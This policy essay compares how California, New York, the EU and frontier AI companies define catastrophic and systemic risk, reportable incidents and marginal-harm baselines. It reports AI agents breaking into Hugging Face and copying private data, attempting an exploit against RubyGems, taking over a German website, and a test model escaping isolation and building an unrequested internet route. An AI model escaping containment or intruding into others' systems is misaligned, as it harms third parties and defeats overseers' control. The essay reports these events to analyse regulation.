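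- In October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session, as Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reported. Anthropic told Newsom that month that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.
- In early December, Newsom was planning an order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster, according to Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*.

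The Carnegie Endowment's November report *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. New York will soon have the same problem. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* shows that New York's law copies California's four kinds of incident. The state's shorter deadline would bring in reports faster, but it would not make the Hugging Face intrusion reportable.

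### How a near-miss clause could read

The simplest repair would be to restore the July 2025 wording on loss of control. That would probably cover the intrusion, but it would still require some damage, so it would miss the warning in May and perhaps the UK test. A fifth kind of incident could cover the behavior itself:

> A frontier model breaks into or tampers with another party's computer system or software, or tries to, without a person directing it at that target; or it reaches a network its developer had tried to isolate it from. Harm is not required. Events do not count if the testers planned them and they affect only systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

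This clause would cover the Hugging Face intrusion. It would also cover the UK test if the testers had not directed the model at the software project. It would exclude cases in which criminals direct a model at a victim, because including them could make many ordinary hacks reportable. To cover all three of Anthropic's incidents, legislators would also have to extend the clause to models below the frontier.

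The last sentence replaces SB 53's exclusion for evaluations with a narrower one. According to KQED, an early Mythos model escaped from an isolated system in April and messaged the researcher who had dared it to do so. It then built a route to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for. The proposed clause would require a report of the unplanned route to the internet but not of the planned breakout.

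People could still disagree about when the clause applies. A developer with weak barriers might argue that it never "tried to isolate" its model, and it may be unclear whether a model that scans a stranger's server for flaws is trying to break in. The Office of Emergency Services could reduce such disputes by publishing examples of events it expects developers to report.

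## The European Union's "systemic risk" and "serious incident"

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets no number of deaths and no amount of damage for the large-scale risks that it calls systemic. The definition, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, has three parts:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can do a wide range of tasks. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
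2. It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model to the people who use their products.

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but it doesn't specify how much of either makes an impact "significant". *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives examples. Some, such as major accidents, would fit most definitions of catastrophe, but others would not, such as harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

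Suppose 40 companies build hiring software on one model, and the model slightly underrates older applicants. Over several years, thousands of people are denied jobs they should have been offered. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes this, since nobody is physically injured, no property is lost and there is no single incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk could cover it, because the bias affects a fundamental right and spreads through every product built on the model.

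The first part of the definition makes this less certain. A much weaker model could have the same bias, in which case the risk is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of that chapter of the EU's Code of Practice urged the European Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That would exclude many of the social harms that the second part seems to include.

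Because the definition is tied to the most advanced models, it also changes as those models improve. A model that can help a novice make a weapon may be at the frontier in 2026 and well behind it by 2029, but still just as dangerous. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly addresses this. It links systemic risk to the leading models of the time, but says that some models below the state of the art may also pose such risks, for example because so many people use them.

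### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

It is hard to check whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", so the Act adds a scope threshold, presuming that a model has them if the developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. This is a tenth of California's figure, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to fall under the EU's systemic risk rules but is not a frontier model in California. The EU also has no revenue test, so a startup has the same basic duties as OpenAI, although the Code allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply.

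A developer can rebut the presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In that notification, it can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the Commission's guidelines, this argument should rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For instance, a developer that had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations inefficiently could show that its model performed far below the leading ones. The Commission must reject an argument that is not "sufficiently substantiated", so the presumption stands if the evidence is inconclusive.

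The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

The leaders of the Code's safety drafting assumed as they wrote that the systemic risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years, and the threshold might then no longer single out the most advanced ones. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the Act directs it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. But the July 27, 2026 text on the Commission's *Article 51* page still had the original figure.

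### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code's safety chapter describes one way to do it. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by other means. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
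- cyber offense, which means help with hacking or hacking by the model itself
- harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort what large groups of people, or people with important decisions to make, believe or do

Harmful manipulation has no direct counterpart in California's definition. If a foreign government used a model to hold millions of personalized conversations and swing a close election, the result would not meet California's threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but as a signatory to the EU's Code of Practice, it must still assess harmful manipulation.

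Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from the kinds of harm in the Act's definition and considering what is known about the model and similar models, including past incidents. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes this process and the risk scenarios that companies then develop. A company that finds its model encouraging delusions in vulnerable users could therefore have to treat this as a systemic risk, even though it isn't one of the four. The company would first have to decide that the harm was large enough and specific enough to advanced models, and it has an incentive to decide otherwise.

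### Each company draws its own lines

The Code doesn't set the level at which any of these risks becomes unacceptable. Each company writes a Safety and Security Framework containing its own "systemic risk acceptance criteria", the tests it will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include tiers based on what a model can do. The company must justify the tiers, describe the safeguards each would require, and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

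Two signatories can therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar models. One might set its first biological tier at helping a novice reproduce a known pathogen, and the other at helping experts design a new one. A model that could do only the first would need extra safeguards at one company and perhaps none at the other. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for developers, describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause "large-scale harm", which is no more exact than the Act. In practice, each company's tiers therefore mostly determine which models need extra safeguards.

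If a company finds a risk unacceptable under the criteria it has written, it must add safeguards and assess the risk again, and it may not go ahead with the model until the risk is acceptable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the same cycle. California's law has no such step. The European rule is formally stricter, but a company that sets lenient criteria will rarely have to stop.

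### Who can object

The main check is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models. A signatory must notify the Office of its framework and, before putting each model on the market, send the Office a report on that model's risks and safeguards. The framework has to be "state-of-the-art", so the Office could object to tiers much looser than those of other leading companies. When a signatory updates its framework, it must record what changed and why. Anthropic has published similar records for its own policy, but signatories commit to a regulator that they will keep them.

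The Code also limits how freely companies can interpret it. Signatories accept that it needs "purposive interpretation", reading each clause in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and that they must follow any guidance from the AI Office. This is close to Lon Fuller's view of how to read the rule about vehicles in the park. A signatory would have trouble defending a literal reading that defeated a clause's purpose, and so would the AI Office if it used such a reading against a company.

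Outsiders can also raise objections. The Scientific Panel can send the Commission formal alerts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies and another for businesses that build on their models. None of these groups can overrule a company's criteria, but they can give the AI Office a reason to examine those criteria.

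### What counts as a serious incident

The developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of the Act as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
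- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In the European Union, a single death is enough to make an event a "serious incident", however the AI caused it. In California, an event that causes a single death is reportable only if the death results from a loss of control or from unauthorized access to a model's weights.

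The Code sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

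The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company not to report one.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* observes that the Code also leaves open the criteria for reporting. As the table shows, cybersecurity breaches have a deadline in the Code but are missing from the Act's four outcomes. It is therefore unclear whether signatories have committed to reporting every serious breach or only those that also lead to one of the four outcomes.

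### The July intrusion under European rules

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt, and a site for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. That leaves harm to property or fundamental rights as possible grounds for calling it a serious incident. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, a different category in the Act, suggests weighing how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. By that test, the property damage looks modest, since the agents mostly copied data and left the originals in place.

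A better argument rests on fundamental rights. The agents copied some private data, and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. If the data included information about identifiable people, the intrusion may well have led to a breach of data protection law. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches is an even simpler fit, if it adds to the Act's list.

Legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the agents had broken into the same servers but copied only public code, they would have shown the same ability and the same disregard for limits, but there would be no argument for reporting based on personal data.

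OpenAI did report the intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). California's emergency services office had decided that the intrusion did not meet the state's definition of a reportable incident. Counting from the day OpenAI connected the attack to its models, its deadline under the Code would have been July 25 if the five-day limit applied, or August 4 if the 15-day limit did.

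OpenAI did not report two other incidents that Euractiv describes. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum. In the other, independent researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident but had received no formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

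That reading is defensible for the German website. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) found that the takeover did not clearly fit any of the Act's four outcomes. Hennis believed that OpenAI had reported it anyway. Euractiv's later account contradicts this, but the legal analysis holds whether or not OpenAI filed a report.

Hennis also points out that the Code uses a wider category, "near misses", which does not appear in the Act. Companies must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can require them to reassess their framework or update their report on a model. California's law has nothing similar. However, the company decides whether an event was a near miss, and the AI Office may never hear of one the company considers unimportant.

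### Does the Act reach a model that escapes from a test?

A more basic objection is that the Act may not have applied to the intrusion at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model has a matching exception. OpenAI never meant to release the research model responsible for most of the attack.

Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official replied, also to Euronews, that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which quotes both of them, reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a lab.

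The Act's text supports Scannell's position on the research model. The exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and a model's escape does not meet that condition. The exemption also excludes testing in "real-world conditions", outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents did reach the real world, but the definition covers tests that a developer deliberately runs there to gather data, which OpenAI did not do.

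The Commission has a stronger argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that played a smaller part. If it was already on sale in the EU at the time, OpenAI's duties for that model had begun, and it may not matter that this copy was being tested.

Scannell also said that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping from tests, which weakens his claim that it is clear. If the drafters had no such event in mind, they did not decide to exempt it. This is what Waismann called open texture, and it gives the Commission's analogy some force. Research is exempt so that companies can experiment without burdening the public, but an experiment in which an agent breaks into another company's servers burdens that company.

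### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). The intrusion happened between those dates, so OpenAI may have had a duty to report it, but the Commission could not yet have penalized the company for failing to do so.

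Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported. The Commission does not appear to have found that either company broke the Act.

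The AI Office has limited staff for this work. The leaders of the Code's safety drafting had endorsed a proposal for 100 people in the Office's safety unit and 200 on the Act as a whole. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put the number working on safety at 40. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission then announced 38 more employees for the Office. Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have 78 people.

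The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, seems to have left the definitions of "systemic risk" and "serious incident" unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, added two prohibitions and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Office now also oversees AI systems offered by the company that made the underlying model. Legislators also revised the definition of "safety component", which helps determine which systems are high-risk, according to the official text on EUR-Lex.

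### Coverage against notice

The case for the European approach is that some of the worst effects of AI may not be measurable in deaths. Manipulation, discrimination and dependence on a few companies' models can build up over years without any single incident. A general standard can also cover dangers nobody foresaw when the law was written.

The EU's broad definition gives companies less warning of what the law requires. A developer in California knows that an accident with 30 casualties is below the threshold for catastrophic risk, but a developer in Europe has no figure and must guess whether the AI Office would call the risk systemic. OpenAI uses a figure close to California's in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for both laws. If other companies do the same, Europe could end up with California's threshold in practice, and the slow social harms that the broad definition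 was meant to include would be the first to be excluded.

The lack of notice is easier to defend for the duty to assess risks than for the duty to report incidents. A company has months to assess risks and can discuss its tiers with the AI Office before anything goes wrong. It may have only two or five days to report an incident, which leaves little time to work out what "serious" means. Penalties make the uncertainty more expensive. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Hennis, so one with €20 billion in sales could face a fine of €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and its rules are much easier to understand.

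## Google DeepMind and Meta: counting only the harm a model adds

If a terrorist makes a toxin with a model's help but could have made it just as easily from a textbook, the model has added little or no harm. Google DeepMind and Meta build this idea into their capability thresholds. A company measures the harm a model adds, called its marginal harm, against a chosen state of the world, called the baseline. Two companies can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about its marginal harm if they choose different baselines.

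### Google DeepMind's two baselines

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 17, 2026, appears to be still in force. A model reaches the Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The levels for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation use the same phrase, and the company's 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro uses nearly the same one.

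Google DeepMind explains in a footnote that "additional" means "relative to a baseline without generative AI". A rival's release therefore does not affect whether a Google model reaches one of these levels.

When Google DeepMind next decides whether its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company writes, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept weaker protection against theft if similar models are no better protected. The company therefore classifies a model against a fixed baseline, but its choice of safeguards depends partly on other models, which change over time. For models that speed up AI research, its list of factors for judging deployment safeguards doesn't include rivals' models, possibly because a rival's carelessness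 doesn't make Google's own systems safer.

Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe" harm. In April it added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at the research group GovAI, welcomed the new tier but pointed out that the two levels for chemical and biological weapons differ only in those adjectives. An attack that killed 300 people could fall under either level.

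### A calculation with invented numbers

Marginal harm is a subtraction:

marginal harm = expected harm with the model − expected harm at the baseline

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a biological attack would kill 100,000 people and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year without generative AI. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year. Company A then releases a model that raises the chance to 0.9 percent, which raises the expected harm to 900 deaths a year. The model's marginal harm is the difference, 800 expected deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die.

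Whether this is "additional expected harm at severe scale" depends on whether the added expected harm or the attack itself has to be severe. Google DeepMind's wording fits either reading. If severe harm starts at 1,000 deaths, the model falls short on the first reading but easily qualifies on the second. The second reading would also cover a model that raised the chance of the attack from 0.1 to 0.101 percent, so it needs a further rule about how large an increase matters.

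Real estimates are much less certain than these. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind called its estimates "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data" and described them as useful for deciding which scenarios to prioritize. In the example, if the true chance with the model were 1.2 percent instead of 0.9 percent, the model's marginal harm would be 1,100 deaths, which would exceed a threshold of 1,000 on either reading.

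### Meta replaces "uniquely enable"

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, appears to be the company's current policy. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. It then writes threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome and tests how much a model would contribute to them. Meta does not say how many casualties count as "large-scale". For loss of control, it treats the failure of a safeguard, such as the ability to monitor a running model, as the outcome to prevent, and does not try to list the eventual harms.

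In 2025, Meta's main test for its top risk level was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The 2026 version of its policy mostly replaces this with "substantially contribute to". Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and a substantial contributor as "a material factor".

The difference matters most when several models are equally dangerous. Suppose two companies each release a model that can guide a novice through making the same weapon. Neither model uniquely enables an attack, because the novice could have used the other one, but each can substantially contribute to one. Under the old test, each company could have cited the other's model as a reason not to count the harm from its own.

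Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new framework "more rigorous". The new test is indeed easier for a model to meet, but Meta also changed its response when a model meets it. In 2025, the response was "Stop" for a Critical model and "Do not release" for a High one. These are now "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Meta still cannot deploy either kind of model until safeguards have reduced its risk to the moderate level, so the duty to mitigate could be demanding if Meta judges its safeguards strictly.

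A model can qualify as Critical in two ways, one of which keeps the old phrase "uniquely enable". A model qualifies if releasing it could uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment. It also qualifies if merely continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario.

Meta's baseline is less consistent than Google DeepMind's. Meta's framework includes an outcome only if people could not achieve it with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI". That baseline is fixed, but Meta also uses uplift studies, which compare people who have the new model with a control group that can use "existing AI models". A model no better than its rivals would show no uplift in such a study, even if all of them could help a novice kill thousands of people.

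The cyberattack scenarios are ambiguous too. Meta compares an attack's cost with what is "feasible within the ecosystem absent Frontier AI capabilities". The natural meaning is a baseline without any company's frontier models. But Meta defines "Frontier AI" as a model that it is developing, so read literally, the baseline still includes rivals' models.

Some of Meta's tests avoid the problem by measuring ability directly, so their results don't depend on what other companies have released. A model stays at the Moderate level for the main hacking scenarios if it solves fewer than 75 percent of the simple puzzles in every category, with ten attempts at each puzzle. One sign of a High model is the ability to break into a realistic company network without setting off any alarms.

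### How three small releases add up

If the baseline includes whatever rivals have released, every release raises it for the next company. Suppose companies B and C follow A with better models, each able to do everything the earlier ones could, and that a release counts as severe if it adds at least 1,000 expected deaths a year. These numbers are also invented:

| Latest release | Yearly chance of attack | Expected deaths a year | Added to the previous total | Added to the world without generative AI |
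|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 100 | – | – |
| Company A | 0.9% | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| Company B | 1.7% | 1,700 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Company C | 2.5% | 2,500 | 800 | 2,400 |

No release reaches 1,000 expected deaths a year when measured against the moving baseline, yet together they add 2,400. This can happen even if every company acts in good faith, and a fourth company could add another 800. Against the fixed baseline, B and C both cross the threshold.

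A single company could do the same thing by comparing each update of its model only with the previous one. Google DeepMind guards against this by comparing each update with the last version it fully assessed, so small gains add up until they trigger a new assessment. Its allowance for rivals' models has no similar protection.

A good argument for the moving baseline is that it measures what a company's own decision will change. If C withholds its model, expected deaths fall by 800, not 2,400, because the other two models are still available. If C's model were no better than B's, withholding it might save nobody. Under a fixed baseline, C would then have to give up a useful product without preventing the harm.

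But a policy governs many decisions, and each company's decisions affect the others. If all three companies used the fixed baseline and had effective safeguards, B and C would have to apply them, and the total might stay near 900 instead of reaching 2,500 as it does with the moving baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a marginal risk argument as one that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company acting alone may be unable to avoid those risks, which is also Anthropic's reason for no longer promising to act alone. But a government that regulated all three companies could avoid them.

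Anthropic deals with this mainly through disclosure. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks "in absolute terms", even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Under these rules, company C could still release its model, but if it reported its 800 deaths it would also have to admit that the total was high.

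### Fixing the baseline in time

A company can also stop the baseline from rising by tying it to a fixed date. OpenAI uses its 2021 baseline for known biological and chemical weapons in both its compliance document and the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic measures help with novel weapons against the best AI models of 2023, but it offers that year only as an example and gives no year for known weapons.

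The baseline year matters because the best models of 2023 included OpenAI's GPT-4. Any help GPT-4 could provide is therefore part of Anthropic's baseline, but counts as added help under OpenAI's.

| Company | Baseline for the threshold | How rivals' models can count |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No generative AI (misuse levels) | May lower the safeguards or security needed |
| Meta | No general-purpose AI, for choosing outcomes | Control groups in uplift studies may use them |
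| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 (biology and chemistry); its researchers in 2024 (AI self-improvement) | May lower the safeguards needed, under conditions |
| Anthropic | Best AI models of 2023 (novel weapons) | May help justify going ahead, with disclosure |

California's exclusion for public information is a middle position, since it does not count another model's answers as a public source.

### What a fixed baseline costs

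A baseline tied to a past date becomes harder to test against every year. A trial of OpenAI's threshold would ideally compare novices who use the model with novices who have only the tools of 2021. Researchers could give the second group an old copy of the web, but they could not remove what the volunteers had already learned from chatbots. By 2030, biology students who have never studied with a chatbot may be hard to find. Meta's control group is much easier to assemble because its members can use existing models.

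The threshold also stops separating dangerous models from ordinary ones. If AI keeps improving, even small, free models will eventually give a novice much more help than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI would then have to treat nearly every new model as High, including some far weaker than models anyone could download. Its safeguards would block legitimate questions from students and biologists while doing little to stop a terrorist, who could use another model.

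The obvious remedy, choosing a later year, brings back the original problem. In the example, if the companies moved their baseline from the year before A's release to the year after C's, 2,400 expected deaths would drop out of the calculation at once. If a company regularly updates its fixed baseline, it is using a moving baseline that changes less often and by larger amounts.

Finally, a dated baseline holds other technology constant as well as AI. Suppose laboratory equipment becomes much cheaper by 2030. A novice with a model and the new equipment will do better than one with the tools of 2021, and a careless evaluator would attribute the whole improvement to the model. Google DeepMind does not specify whether its baseline is the present world without generative AI or the world before generative AI existed. The first would avoid this problem, but it will become difficult to imagine once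 AI has helped design the equipment.

Given these drawbacks, companies have reason to report two figures rather than abandon the fixed baseline. The increase in risk since a fixed year shows how dangerous the situation has become, and the increase over existing models shows how much harm one company could prevent by withholding its model. A company that publishes only the second figure can leave readers thinking that the danger is small.

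### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's baseline of 2021 helps determine whether a model is High in biology, but rivals can still affect which safeguards it needs. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

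1. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The case for the clause is that strict safeguards may achieve little once an equally capable, unprotected model is available. A biologist would lose useful help while an attacker switched to the rival's model. A company facing such a rival might also weaken its safeguards quietly if it had no permitted way to weaken them. This concern was part of why Williams and Freund came to view Anthropic's rewrite more favorably. OpenAI's public acknowledgement would also alert governments to the rival's release.

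One objection is that equally capable models may differ in how easy they are to use. If the rival's model needs expensive hardware and some expertise to run, far fewer people can misuse it than could misuse a popular chatbot. Removing the chatbot's safeguards could then add a lot of risk without adding any new capability.

The third condition is also weak because it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful developer. OpenAI could go from blocking 95 percent of harmful requests to blocking 20 percent and still be more protective than a rival that blocked none. The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival withdraws or fixes its model.

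The first condition could prevent such a large reduction, but OpenAI decides whether it is met, and the answer depends on the baseline. The adjustment might add little risk compared with the world after the rival's release, even though the two companies together might have added a lot compared with the world before it. A stricter clause would count the combined increase in risk and would expire unless OpenAI showed every few months that the rival's model was still available and unprotected.

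OpenAI may not need the clause to take rivals into account. In a separate passage on whether safeguards are sufficient, it tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" without repeating the three conditions. OpenAI may intend the conditions to apply there too, but as written, the group could accept weaker safeguards on a new model because of a rival's release, and OpenAI could maintain that it had not adjusted any requirement and had nothing to announce.

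## A proposal to define AI safety without catastrophe

Company policies count only harm above a high bar, whichever baseline they choose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, question whether the idea of AI safety needs such a bar. The two philosophers, who are writing about a field of research rather than company policies, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI systems.

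Under this definition, studies of discriminatory hiring software and of engineered pandemics both count as safety research. The definition excludes work whose main aim isn't to reduce harm, such as asking whether a government has the right to let an algorithm make certain decisions, or designing new forms of political representation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many researchers would accept the wide definition if asked. They borrow Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are using, and an operative concept, which guides how they apply a word. In practice, they argue, many researchers limit AI safety to catastrophic harm from future systems. Wikipedia's article, for example, first mentions accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but adds that the field is "particularly concerned with existential risks". Other researchers treat AI safety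 as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out much of the philosophy and policy work.

### The argument in steps

The paper is an ameliorative analysis, so it starts from what the concept is for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini name two purposes. The concept should explain why the field's central projects belong together, and it should help reduce harm from AI. They accept that a definition affects harm only indirectly, by influencing which research gets money and which experts governments consult. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

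1. The best concept of AI safety is the one that best serves these two purposes.
2. The field's central projects share the aim of reducing harm from AI. A narrower definition would exclude some of them, and a wider one would add projects with nothing in common.
3. A research community reduces the most harm if it ranks projects, and chooses experts, only by how much harm they can help prevent.
4. A community that adopts the wide definition will do this, while one that limits itself to catastrophe will automatically pass over some useful work.
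5. The wide definition is therefore the best one.

In support of step 2, they point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, that both appear in their training text. Much technical safety work, such as making models harder to trick, also concerns existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe.

For step 4, they imagine two teams that run similar experiments on an existing model. If the field is limited to future catastrophes, only the team that presents its results as a lesson about future systems has done safety research. That team will usually be the one that already accepted the narrow definition. They add that companies could use a narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

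The argument depends most on step 4, which is also its weakest step. A definition of the field determines which projects belong to it, but not how people rank them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume good ranking by imagining a community that chooses projects solely by their expected contribution to reducing harm. A community that always picks the best project can't do worse by having more to pick from, but it is much less clear that a real community would rank projects well.

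Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project would certainly prevent 50 deaths from faulty medical advice. Another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, or 1,000 expected deaths prevented. A funder who knew these figures would choose the pandemic project under either definition. In practice, a funder can verify the 50 deaths prevented but can only guess at the 1-in-10,000 chance, and may prefer the medical project because it can show the results. The catastrophe definition would guard against that mistake. But if the guess were a hundred times too high, the pandemic project would prevent only 10 expected deaths, and the same definition would lead the funder to the worse project. The choice between definitions depends partly on which mistake funders make more often, and the paper offers no evidence on this.

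Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that work on catastrophe would suffer. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it reduced more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not. Their reply again depends on people being able to compare the projects reasonably well.

Step 2 is also open to doubt, because people can share an aim without sharing a field. Heart specialists and cancer specialists both try to reduce harm from disease, yet they have separate journals and conferences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate field for existential risk under any label, but their argument is strongest against calling that field "safety". Neither group of doctors claims the word "medicine" for itself, and the word "safety" can bring funding and a say in policy.

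### How the word has spread

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the word "safety" came to cover so much. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. The concept later expanded vertically, to milder cases such as unintentional or one-off acts, and horizontally, to new kinds of cases such as harassment online or among adults at work.

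Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the study of how to prevent accidents in engineered systems. Safety scientists commonly define a system as safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli argue that AI researchers and governments have since stretched the word horizontally to cover systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically to cover milder effects on mood and emotional wellbeing.

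On this account, extinction and algorithmic bias are both additions to the engineers' concept of safety, so neither side can claim to be defending the original meaning. California's list of deaths, serious injuries and property damage is closer to that concept, though with a far higher minimum level of harm. The European Union's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights, is further from it.

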